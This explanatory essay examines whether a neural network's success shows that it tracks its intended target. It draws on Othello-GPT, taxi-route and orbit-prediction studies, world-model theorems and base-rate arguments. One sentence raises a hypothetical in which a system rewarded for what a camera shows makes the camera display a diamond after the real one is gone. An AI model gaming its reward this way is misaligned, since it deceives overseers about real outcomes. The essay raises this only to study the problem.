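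### A board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a 64-square board. A player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2023). They never gave it a board or the rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions. A version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible first moves did nearly as well, so the model can't simply have been recalling whole games.

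Linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty were wrong about a fifth of the time. More complex probes were wrong on only 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered the activations until the probe's output matched a board with one disc changed, and checked the network's predicted moves against the legal moves on that new board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method worked even for boards that can't arise in a real game.

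Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found later in 2023 that a linear probe succeeds if it classifies discs as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. The two players alternate, so a black disc belongs to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next. A weighted sum of the activations can't easily recover a disc's colour when the network represents discs relative to the player about to move. Using the new labels, the researchers could change how the network represented a disc by adding a vector to the activations, and the predicted moves changed accordingly. Freeborn expects mismatches like this to be common, because networks often divide up a subject differently from people. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers looked for the wrong variable.

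*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two co-authors, argues that the network works out the board from many separate rules, each covering a few squares, and has no general procedure for turning discs over. The interventions are compatible with this because they show that the outputs depend on a board state, but not how the network computes it.

Unlike a general procedure, which handles any line of discs, a set of local rules fails wherever a rule is missing. But an Othello board has a limited number of lines, and a complete set of local rules would give the right board every time. Othello-GPT could therefore rely on local rules and still track the board, though such reliance is a reason to test positions that rarely come up in training.

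### Taxi routes without a street map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Justin Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes in Manhattan. Given a starting point and a destination, the networks almost always produced a legal next turn and usually completed a valid route. A probe could also usually identify the taxi's current junction from the activations.

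The researchers tested whether the networks had something equivalent to a consistent street map, using the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory. In this setting, the theorem requires that two routes to the same junction, on the way to the same destination, allow exactly the same continuations, and that routes to different junctions differ in at least one continuation. The networks often violated these requirements. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by a network's routes, it contained streets that don't exist and could not exist.

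This inconsistency had practical effects when the researchers forced detours, sometimes replacing the network's choice with a different legal turn and letting it continue. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the success rate of a network trained on shortest routes fell from about 99% to about two thirds. If routes had forty turns, about a third would include at least one detour, so a fall of that size would mean that a single detour was usually enough to make the network fail. A network trained on random wanderings did much better, probably because its training data included many more junctions approached from odd directions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of the field, draws the lesson that success at each step doesn't guarantee coherence over a long sequence.

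### The inductive-bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed a test that doesn't require finding the relevant activations. It examines how a network generalises after a little further training, or fine-tuning, on a new task. They begin with a hypothesis about the state that the network should have learned, such as the Othello board. The procedure is then as follows:

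1. Give each possible state a label of 0 or 1 at random, so that any two sequences of moves leading to the same board share a label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples.
3. Repeat this with new random labels until there are 100 copies.
4. Run every copy on the same set of held-out sequences.
5. Measure how often the copies give the same answer to two sequences that lead to the same board, and how often they give different answers to two that lead to different boards.

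A hundred examples leave most sequences unlabelled, so each copy has to extrapolate. If the original network organises games by their boards, its copies should extend a label from one sequence to others that reach the same board. On both measures, 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

A transformer trained on 20 million Othello games had a same-board score of 0.70 and a different-board score of 0.62. An untrained transformer, fine-tuned in the same way, scored 0.71 and 0.84. So learning to play legal moves gave the network no stronger tendency to use the board on new tasks. The networks tended to treat different boards that allowed the same next moves as alike. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one of the networks to draw the board, it often drew an incorrect board that allowed the same legal moves as the correct one.

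These results fit the Othello-GPT interventions better than they first appear to. Li and colleagues judged success by whether the predicted moves were legal, which is also what the original training rewarded. A network can use an internal board state to choose legal moves and still not use that state when fine-tuned to answer a different question.

In their main example, planetary motion, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation ($R^2 > 0.9999$). Under Newton's laws, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. In a version of the test for continuous quantities, the fine-tuned copies gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

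Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force. This should be easy for a model that has learned Newton's law, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them, but the predictions were poor. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on the transformer's predictions for five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, one of which was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. With a comparison model that received the true state, the search recovered the correct law each time. They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for each task.

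### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it measures

One reply is that the test damages the network. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* and compared fine-tuning with probes that leave the network unchanged. They tested each method on 50 sets of orbits outside the training conditions.

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
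|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Small nonlinear probe on the unchanged network | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning had weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the same mass. They also found the opposite error, in which fine-tuning apparently added information that the network didn't contain before. In supernova simulations, networks predicted badly and the linear probe found almost no trace of the gas's internal energy, yet full fine-tuning reached a correlation of 0.71.

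This is a good reason not to treat poor performance after fine-tuning as proof that the information is missing, but it doesn't account for all of Vafa and colleagues' evidence. They fitted their strange formulas to a network fine-tuned on thousands of systems with stars of different masses, so narrow data can't be the whole explanation. The formula Internò and colleagues obtained from their probe isn't Newton's law either, because it adds a $1/r^2$ term to a leftover term instead of multiplying it by the masses. Their main result comes from reading the force from the network, so it doesn't show that the network uses force to predict the orbit.

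### Training that leads to Kepler or to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original transformer hadn't learned Newtonian mechanics and look for the cause in its training. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together. When Liu and colleagues probed the released network, they could recover the coordinates only roughly ($R^2$ of 0.86). A network that represents positions this imprecisely would have difficulty calculating distances, and therefore forces.

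Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous numbers and added noise to the past positions during training, to make the network robust to its own small errors. Then they varied how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, probes recovered the shape and orientation of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, probes recovered the force better than the orbit's shape and orientation, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 for the force. They call the 100-position network Keplerian, because it fits an ellipse and continues along it, and the two-position network Newtonian.

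The two-position result is weaker evidence of a Newtonian mechanism than it seems. For short time steps, the planet's acceleration $a_t$ satisfies

$$r_{t+1} - 2r_t + r_{t-1} \approx a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where $r_t$ is its position at time $t$ and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. The acceleration, and with it the force on a planet of given mass, is thus close to a weighted sum of the two positions the network receives and the one it has to predict. If its activations retain all three, a linear probe can read the force from any accurate predictor, whether or not the network calculates force as a separate step. Changing the force state and checking whether the predicted position moves by the right amount would be a better test. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes reveal only implicit knowledge.

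The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. A developer who kept the best predictor would therefore discard the Newtonian network. That would be a mistake only if the target were force. The ellipse is a real feature of the orbit, and tracking it is adequate for predicting where an undisturbed planet will be next year, but not if a passing body deflects the planet. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would handle such unfamiliar cases better. However, *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Botev and colleagues in which building in stronger physical assumptions didn't consistently improve what models learned about motion.

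### The claim that networks contain explanations

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network can succeed on new data only by using regularities in its training data, and that the internal steps by which it does so amount to an explanation of its answers. Researchers can try to extract that explanation. They call the result faithful if it matches the network's activations at each layer as well as its outputs. The account of addition on a clock comes close to this standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conjecture that people can understand the procedures that generalising networks learn.

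The claim is too vague to refute as it stands. Every network, even one that has memorised a list, produces its answers by some series of steps, so if any such series counts as an explanation, the claim can't be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that some networks memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb, and that what counts as a good explanation depends on how much precision one wants.

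A testable version of the conjecture would set in advance how precise an explanation must be and how long it can be. A network that did well on a wide range of new inputs would refute it if no explanation within those limits matched the network's activations and correctly predicted the effects of interventions. This is difficult to show, because a failed search might only mean that the researchers had looked for the wrong features, such as black and white instead of mine and theirs. Small networks would be the fairest test, since researchers can search them most thoroughly. Othello-GPT may already be a difficult case. If its shortest faithful explanation is a list of thousands of local rules, the conjecture would hold only if such a list counts as something people can understand.

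Even if Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right, the explanation inside a network may concern a proxy, as it would in Classifier B. Extracting it would still show the agency what was wrong before anyone used the network at the beach.

### When behaviour and internal evidence disagree

Suppose a network's answers follow the animal however the background changes, but no probe can find an internal state that corresponds to the animal. The network must still carry information about the animal, since its answers vary with it. The probes have missed that information, and the agency can still rely on the network for the kinds of picture it has tested.

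If a probe detects the animal in a network's internal state but the network's answers depend on the grass, the unused state doesn't count as tracking, though it may make the network easier to repair. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2022 that retraining only the last layer, on data where the background doesn't predict the label, often removes much of a network's reliance on the background.

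A network that scores well on the available tests but looks incoherent inside is a harder case. The best course is to work out which inputs the incoherence should affect and test the network on them, as Vafa, Chen and colleagues did with detours. If the network passes, the internal analysis probably missed something. If nobody can produce the relevant inputs, the internal evidence is a good reason to use the network only in familiar conditions.

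Researchers can also combine the two kinds of test from the start. *LAWFUL* (2026) checked whether a transformer's outputs obeyed the Doppler relation, which links an object's speed to a shift in frequency, and looked for the part of the network responsible. The outputs still obeyed the relation when the researchers sped up or slowed down recorded body movements beyond the training range. But the researchers changed the speed of the whole body uniformly, so the network might fail when only an arm speeds up.

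Sometimes two internal methods disagree, as with the interventions on Othello-GPT and the inductive-bias probe. Which result matters then depends on how the network will be used. Someone who will run it as it is should give more weight to interventions on the unchanged network. A laboratory that plans to fine-tune it for a new task needs to know what survives fine-tuning, so the damage Internò and colleagues found is relevant.

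## Asking whether broad success requires tracking

A rule that relies on a proxy can do well at one task in one place, but doing well at many tasks in many places is much harder. Suppose the agency uses Classifier B in a dozen regions and tells it what share $g$ of each region's photographs have a background that matches the animal. B could then reverse its answers wherever cows usually stand on sand. The best score B could get from the background alone is the larger of $g$ and $1-g$. That is 95% in the original collection and 100% where the background never matches the animal, but below 85% wherever $g$ lies between 15% and 85%. If the agency also wanted the network to count the animals or find the calves, the background would help even less.

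Several theorems make this argument precise by proving that a system can succeed broadly enough only if its choices encode a model of its surroundings. But "broadly enough" is a very demanding condition, and the model the theorems guarantee isn't quite a state that tracks the target.

### From regulators to causal models

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" proves a weaker theorem than its title suggests. Under strong assumptions, the best regulator always responds to the same state of the system with the same action. Conant and Ashby counted this mapping from states to actions as a model, so even a valve that should always stay half open would be a model of the waterworks.

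John Wentworth, who discussed this weakness in 2021, proposed looking for "selection theorems", results about the internal structure that selection favours across a broad class of environments. He also strengthened the regulator theorem by making the regulator store what it has learned before it receives the input that determines which of many games it will play, so it has to keep whatever any of those games might require.

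Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a result of this kind about changes in the environment. A causal model has an arrow from each cause to its effects and gives the probability of each effect. Unlike a table of correlations, it can predict what will happen if someone changes one of the variables. In their setting, an agent observes some variables and makes a decision, and a utility function scores the outcome. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. The theorem has three main assumptions:

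- The decision doesn't influence the variables that determine the utility, as is usual in classification.
- The best policy depends on how the variables are distributed.
- The agent knows which change has occurred, and its regret is at most $\delta$ after every local intervention (a change to a variable that takes no account of the others) and every random mixture of such changes.

The agent's policies under all these changes are then enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. The model is exact if $\delta$ is zero. For small $\delta$, its errors grow in proportion to $\delta$, so it may omit weak causal links. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable changes the spread of an outcome but not its average, and so never affects the best decision.

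Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

Because of the second assumption, the theorem would not apply to the agency's task if every animal were clearly visible. The best policy would then be to name the animal in the picture, whatever the region. A classifier can therefore track its target perfectly without having a causal model. The theorem becomes relevant when some pictures are blurred, because the best guess then depends on where the local cows stand. An agent with low regret in every region would resemble Classifier C, except that it would adjust its use of grass to the region. So a system can use proxies and still succeed robustly, if it relies on them only as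 far as they are reliable in each region.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that pursue varied goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them don't change. The agent sees the current state, has at least two actions, and never chooses at random. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest one.

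Suppose that for every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A robot in a corridor illustrates the extraction. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses a similar corridor to explain its definitions. When the robot tries to step right from the middle square, it succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise stays put. The experimenter doesn't know this figure. She gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can flash a red light and then succeed in at most $k$ of ten attempts to step right from the middle, or it can flash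 a green light and then succeed in more than $k$ of ten attempts.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Better light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Green |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Green |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The experimenter can estimate the probability of a successful step just by watching the lights. A good robot switches from green to red when $k$ goes from 6 to 7, so the median number of successes is 7 and the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred attempts, the switch at 70 would narrow the range to between 0.694 and 0.704. At $k=7$, green has only 62% of red's chance of success, so even an imperfect robot has to switch at the same point if its failure rate $\delta$ is below 38%.

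A goal of ten attempts already has depth 21, because each attempt adds two steps, getting into position and the outcome, and the light adds one more. At depth 1,001 and with $\delta = 0.1$, the general bound gives an error of at most 0.02 for the robot's step. But for an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the bound is 0.0015, which is more than the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard and still treat such an event as impossible, so this kind of competence wouldn't guarantee good forecasts of record-breaking storms.

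Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent only has to pick the action most likely to work, without estimating how likely it is to work, so even perfect choices don't usefully narrow down the probabilities. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a world model in a network that only labels slides.

Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half, and to environments that the agent can only partly observe. Agents that randomise must still encode the environment, though the bound for them is looser.

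### What the theorems leave open

No real test is nearly as broad as these theorems assume. The metastasis network passed a test at one new hospital, whereas the causal theorem assumes low regret after every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable. The agency could sample many goals and use the holdout bound to limit the average failure rate, but the theorems require a limit that holds for each goal.

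Falling short of this standard may not matter much. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate probabilities on average from agents that failed completely at some goals. It is unknown whether this result holds for large networks. The transformer that predicted orbits almost perfectly without yielding Newton's law is not a counterexample, because it was trained on only one task.

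Succeeding at varied goals also requires different knowledge from succeeding in varied environments. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent could predict how two features will change after any of its actions without knowing which of them causes the other. Those predictions would be enough for new goals in the same environment, but might not be if someone intervened on one of the features.

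Even if a model can be extracted, the system may not use it. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model. The robot could contain the list "green for $k$ up to 6, red from 7", and the experimenter would still extract a probability of about 0.7, although no state in the robot stands for that probability. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for everything from video generators to action policies that contain a model only implicitly. However, a list of answers to every possible goal would be impossibly long, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A network of realistic size would have to compress the list, and calculating answers from the probabilities is one good way to do so, so it is plausible, though not proven, that the network has a usable model.

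The model may also leave out the intended target, or the system may represent the target without pursuing it. An agent has to know about jumping and monsters to reach the end of varied CoinRun levels, but it doesn't have to know about the coin. In the vault example, a system rewarded for what the camera shows could represent the diamond accurately and still choose actions that make the camera show a diamond after the real one is gone.

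### Whether fitness beats truth

Perception researchers have a similar dispute about evolution. Many assume that natural selection makes perception more accurate, because animals that see the world as it is should do better. The psychologist Donald Hoffman, the mathematician Chetan Prakash and their colleagues reply that selection depends only on fitness. They compare perception to a computer's desktop, where icons are useful without looking like the circuits they control.

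An invented example shows how an inaccurate perceiver can win. Pools of water come in four equally common depths. Drinking from a pool of either middle depth is worth 7 points. Drinking from the shallowest pools, which are stagnant, or the deepest, which hide crocodiles, is worth 1. One creature has one signal for the two shallower depths and another for the two deeper ones. Pools in each half are worth 4 points on average, so its signals don't help it choose. A second creature has one signal for the two middle depths and another for the two extremes. If each creature chooses between two random pools, the first averages 4 points and the second 5.5.

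Hoffman and Prakash's group generalised this into the "fitness beats truth" theorem, which *Further N-Frame networking dynamics of conscious observer-self agents* adopts. If a creature has $|X|$ distinct perceptual states, the probability that a strategy tuned to fitness beats one tuned to truth is at least

$$\frac{|X|-3}{|X|-1}$$

which is 78% for ten states and 98% for a hundred. Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020), in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, argued further that payoffs almost never preserve the structure of the world. If eight depths had different payoffs assigned at random, for example, the payoffs would rise or fall steadily with depth in only 2 of 40,320 cases. *Interfacing consciousness* concludes that when someone sees an apple, the probability that an apple exists independently of how they observe it is "almost certainly zero".

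These probabilities depend on counting all possible payoffs, including ones that jump wildly from one depth to the next. Real payoffs usually change gradually and for physical reasons, so we can infer little about the payoffs animals face from a theorem about randomly chosen ones.

Manolo Martínez raised a different objection in 2019, with a family of counterexamples in which no single signal reveals what is useful. Suppose a red root is edible in spring and a white one in autumn. Neither colour nor season alone carries information about value. A creature that combines them needs an eye that registers colour accurately, since the eye can't register a payoff that also depends on the season, which it doesn't detect.

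Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, considered creatures with several goals. A person may want to eat a fruit at one moment and throw it at another, but the fruit looks the same when the goal changes. In their evolutionary simulations, the difference between fitness-tuned perception and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent goals increased.

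Suppose the creature also needs to wade across the pools, which is safe only at the two shallower depths. A signal for "good to drink" doesn't distinguish the pools that are safe to wade from those that aren't. With four signals, one for each combination of drinkable or not and wadeable or not, the creature can distinguish all four depths. Its perception has then become accurate about depth, even though selection rewarded only usefulness.

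The two sides are closer than their slogans make them seem. In *Objects of consciousness* (2014), Hoffman and Prakash grant that perception carries information about fitness, and that fitness can count as part of objective reality. So even on their view, perception tracks something real, though perhaps not the feature we would call the target.

Berke and colleagues' result also depends on perception being inflexible. A creature with one eye for drinking and another for wading could use a different shortcut in each. Similarly, a large network may have room for a separate rule for each task. Broad success is therefore better evidence of tracking when the tasks have to share internal states, or when there are far more tasks than the network could handle with separate rules.

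### Networks that end up alike

If few solutions work across many tasks, different networks with broad training should come to resemble one another. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data and objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces", as *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them. Their evidence included image and language models whose representations became more alike as the models improved.

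One way to measure this is to give two models the same items, such as photographs and their captions, and find each item's nearest neighbours in each model. The more neighbours the two lists share, the more alike the models are. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items.

The results depend on the measure. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected both measures for chance similarity. Neighbour overlap still grew with model size, but the growth in CKA largely disappeared, so they concluded that models converge only on local structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes part of this loss to how the correction handles comparisons over many layers, and treats global convergence as an open question.

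Similarity can also come from design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike (CKA 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). It argues that the similarity remaining after training comes from shared architecture and shared data statistics. This result is a useful baseline, but it is less relevant to agreement between language models and image models, which process different inputs.

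The shared-data explanation is more serious. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for similarity overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging towards. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, and both their photographs and their writing tend to put cows in meadows. If the agency trained twenty networks of different designs on its photographs, they might all agree in placing a camel in a meadow close to the cows, because they all use the meadow as a proxy for cows. A language model trained on stories about farms might do the same.

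Comparing models whose training data contain different proxies would be more informative. If one collection showed cows mostly on grass and another mostly on sand, and both networks still represented a cow on a beach as similar to other cows, shared habits of photography couldn't explain the match. Without such a comparison, convergence shows that models have found some of the same regularities, but not which ones.

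### Problems that no one had solved

A system that solves a problem nobody has solved before can't be repeating a known answer, so such successes are a good test of the idea that selection only rewards fitting the past. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a formal language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step.

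Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings, Astra resolved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page counted 17 solved by anyone as of 29 October, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI.

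These successes are hard to attribute to luck. Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, and on a first examination Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments for each. Random search would almost never produce a valid proof of this kind once, let alone repeatedly and by different routes. Something in the system must be sensitive to which steps are likely to lead to a proof. The system may have learned this from thousands of earlier proofs, since a solution to an open problem can combine known techniques, but it succeeded on problems whose answers weren't in its training data.

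Much of Astra's success nevertheless depends on the proof checker, Lean, which let it try an idea, see it fail and try another. In the main run, 66 attempts reached no result that counted, and Lean ensured that none of them could pass as a success. The score therefore shows that Astra can sometimes find a proof, but not that it could tell its good arguments from its bad ones without Lean. To test that, one could ask Astra how likely each argument is to be valid before Lean checks it, then compare the estimates with Lean's results.

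OpenAI's October release shows the same selection on a larger scale. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company published 722 manuscripts after a model tried about 4,000 problems. Three have since been withdrawn, all from the group without Lean proofs.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended question. An earlier set of OpenAI's proofs still needed a mathematician to confirm that each statement captured the open problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Adamczewski and Bloom describe another project's work on an Erdős question that used the word "density" without saying which kind. An AI system disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, and a third remains open. Still, the gap between score and target is much smaller here than in most tests, because an accepted proof settles the formal statement.

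Few other fields have a check this reliable that takes so little time and money. A chemist can test a proposed drug in the laboratory, but slowly and at some expense, and a forecaster learns whether a storm warning was right only after people have acted on it. A mathematician can benefit from a system that solves only 2 of 68 problems, because Lean rejects the failed attempts. A hospital that wants a network to find metastases has no such filter, so the network has to be right about nearly every slide.

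## Weighing the argument from success to tracking

Shift tests and internal tests require time, data and access that a buyer may not have. The no-miracles argument would let the buyer infer tracking from success alone. In terms of probability, the argument depends on how often systems that track their targets succeed, how often other systems succeed, and how common tracking is overall.

### The missing base rate

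Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel applied the argument from success to AI systems in 2024. A network contains no sentences that could be approximately true, so they speak of accurate representation, which a map can also achieve. They count a system as successful if it has made many correct novel predictions. Their premises are that a system is likely to succeed if it accurately represents its target and unlikely to succeed if it doesn't. They conclude that a successful system probably represents its target accurately. "Tracks" can replace "accurately represents" without changing the probability arithmetic.

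Colin Howson objected in 2000 that the usual argument, applied to a single theory, commits the base-rate fallacy of ignoring how common something was before the evidence came in. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, illustrates the fallacy with a disease that one person in a thousand has. A test detects every case but gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 100,000 people, it flags the 100 who are ill and 4,995 who aren't. Someone with a positive result therefore has only a 2% chance of being ill.

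Success is like a positive result on a diagnostic test. Suppose that 90% of networks that track their targets succeed, and 10% of the others do. If half of all networks track their targets, a successful one has a 90% chance of tracking its target. If only one in a hundred does, the chance is 8%. In both cases, most networks that track their targets succeed and few others do, so these premises can't establish by themselves that a successful network probably tracks its target. A realist could add that accurate theories are common to begin with, but the anti-realist denies this.

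Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, replies that the objection assumes a random draw from a population, which the no-miracles argument doesn't justify. The reply has some force for networks, because gradient descent doesn't draw them at random. Similarly, a patient who sees a doctor because of symptoms is more likely to be ill than a random passer-by. According to Nyström, Henderson takes the high success rate of science as evidence that scientists' methods favour approximately true theories. But a method can favour something that stays rare. If tracking occurred in one in a million random networks and training made it a thousand times as common, it would still occur in only one in a thousand. Training also doesn't always favour the target. When a handwritten digit and a vehicle both revealed the label, Shah and colleagues' networks used only the digit.

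### Inferring the base rate from the success rate

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann answered Howson in 2018 with a version that starts from a whole field of research instead of one theory. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel adopt it for AI systems. Let $r$ be the share of all tested systems that succeed, $a$ the success rate among those that track their targets, $k$ the success rate among the rest, and $b$ the base rate, the share of all systems that track. Every success comes from one of the two groups, so

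$$r = ab + k(1-b), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad b = \frac{r-k}{a-k}$$

The probability that a successful system tracks its target is then $ab/r$. In the three philosophers' illustration, $a$ is 0.9, $k$ is 0.1 and $r$ is 0.3, so the base rate $b$ is 0.25 and $ab/r$ is 0.75. The argument can therefore work even in a field where most systems fail.

But the result is very sensitive to $k$. In every row of the next table, 30% of all systems and 90% of those that track their targets succeed.

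| Success rate without tracking ($k$) | Share of all systems that track | Share of successful systems that track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.29 | 0.016 | 0.05 |

With the same observed success rate, the odds go from three to one in favour of tracking to about nineteen to one against. Someone who only counts successes can't tell which row describes the field, because one observed rate can't determine both $k$ and $b$, just as early case counts couldn't determine both how fast a disease spreads and how long it lasts. Testing more systems would only give a more precise estimate of $r$, though that precision matters near the bottom of the table. With 1,000 systems, chance typically moves $r$ by about 1.4 points in either direction, more than the one-point gap between $r$ and $k$ in the last row.

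The argument therefore depends on how often systems succeed without tracking, which selectionists dispute. They expect this rate, $k$, to be high because selection keeps whatever scores well. Dawid and Hartmann's version makes the argument valid, in the sense that the conclusion follows if the premises are true and the overall success rate is high enough. Nyström defends this version but accepts that it gives no reason to believe that $k$ is low.

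### Which systems belong in the count

The observed success rate also depends on which systems one counts. Developers discard their failures, so nearly all published networks succeed by some standard. If $r$ is 0.95 while $a$ and $k$ stay at 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives an impossible base rate of 1.06, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The count should also include the abandoned networks. Critics of the argument about theories say that nobody could list every theory scientists ever considered. A laboratory that records all its training runs can list its attempts more completely than a historian of science can, though its records cover only its own methods.

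Florian Boge raised two further challenges to the frequency version. In the first, he asks whether the modest success of other weather forecasters gives us a reason to trust an untested one in ancient Greece, if all we know is that they all talk about the weather. Nyström answers that someone who knows only a theory's field should treat it as a random pick from that field, and that anyone who expects it to do worse has to say why.

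People can usually say why a particular network might differ from the average. A hospital may know that all the training slides came from one laboratory, or that the developers deliberately varied the stain. Such knowledge can lower or raise the estimate, so the average for "AI systems used in science" is a poor starting point for any particular network.

$k$ varies just as much from one test to another. A rule that recognised only which hospital each image came from did well at ranking Zech and colleagues' chest X-rays, and a language model that can't process images beat radiologists on Asadi and colleagues' X-ray questions. These results show that success without tracking is easy to achieve on those tests, though they don't measure $k$, which is a rate over many systems. On open conjectures with a reliable proof checker, however, a system that is insensitive to which steps work would almost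 never succeed.

Boge's second challenge is that incompatible theories can't all be true. Suppose a field's theories fall into ten equal groups, and theories from different groups contradict one another. Then at most a tenth of them can be approximately true. With $a$ at 0.9 and $k$ at 0.1, at most 18% could be successful. If 30% are successful, at least one of the argument's assumptions is wrong. Nyström replies that a realist can keep the observed success rate and give up the low $k$. This preserves the method of estimation but concedes that theories often succeed without being approximately true, which is the point that matters to a selectionist.

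The same reasoning can set a minimum on the number of networks that succeed without tracking. Suppose an agency trains ten networks from different random starts, and all of them score 95%. The networks fall into five pairs, and each pair systematically contradicts the other four about unfamiliar pictures of clearly visible animals. At most one pair can be tracking the animal across those pictures, so at least eight of the ten networks are not tracking it.

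### What a weaker conclusion gains

Concluding that a system is accurate also requires a threshold for accuracy, which Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel leave open. Suppose that, of 300 successful networks, 75 resemble Classifier A, 75 resemble B, and 150 resemble C, which uses grass only when the animal is blurred. If C is accurate enough, 75% of the successful networks count as accurate, but if it isn't, only 25% do.

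The three philosophers apply their standard to everything a system uses to make a prediction, taken as a whole. They defend this with the discovery of Neptune. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier calculated where to look for the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. One of his assumptions came from the Titius–Bode law, a numerical rule that fits the distances of the planets out to Uranus fairly well. It puts Neptune almost 39 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, but the true figure is about 30. The prediction succeeded even though one of the rules behind it was badly wrong for this planet. A network could likewise be accurate overall but wrong in the part that matters most for a hospital's patients.

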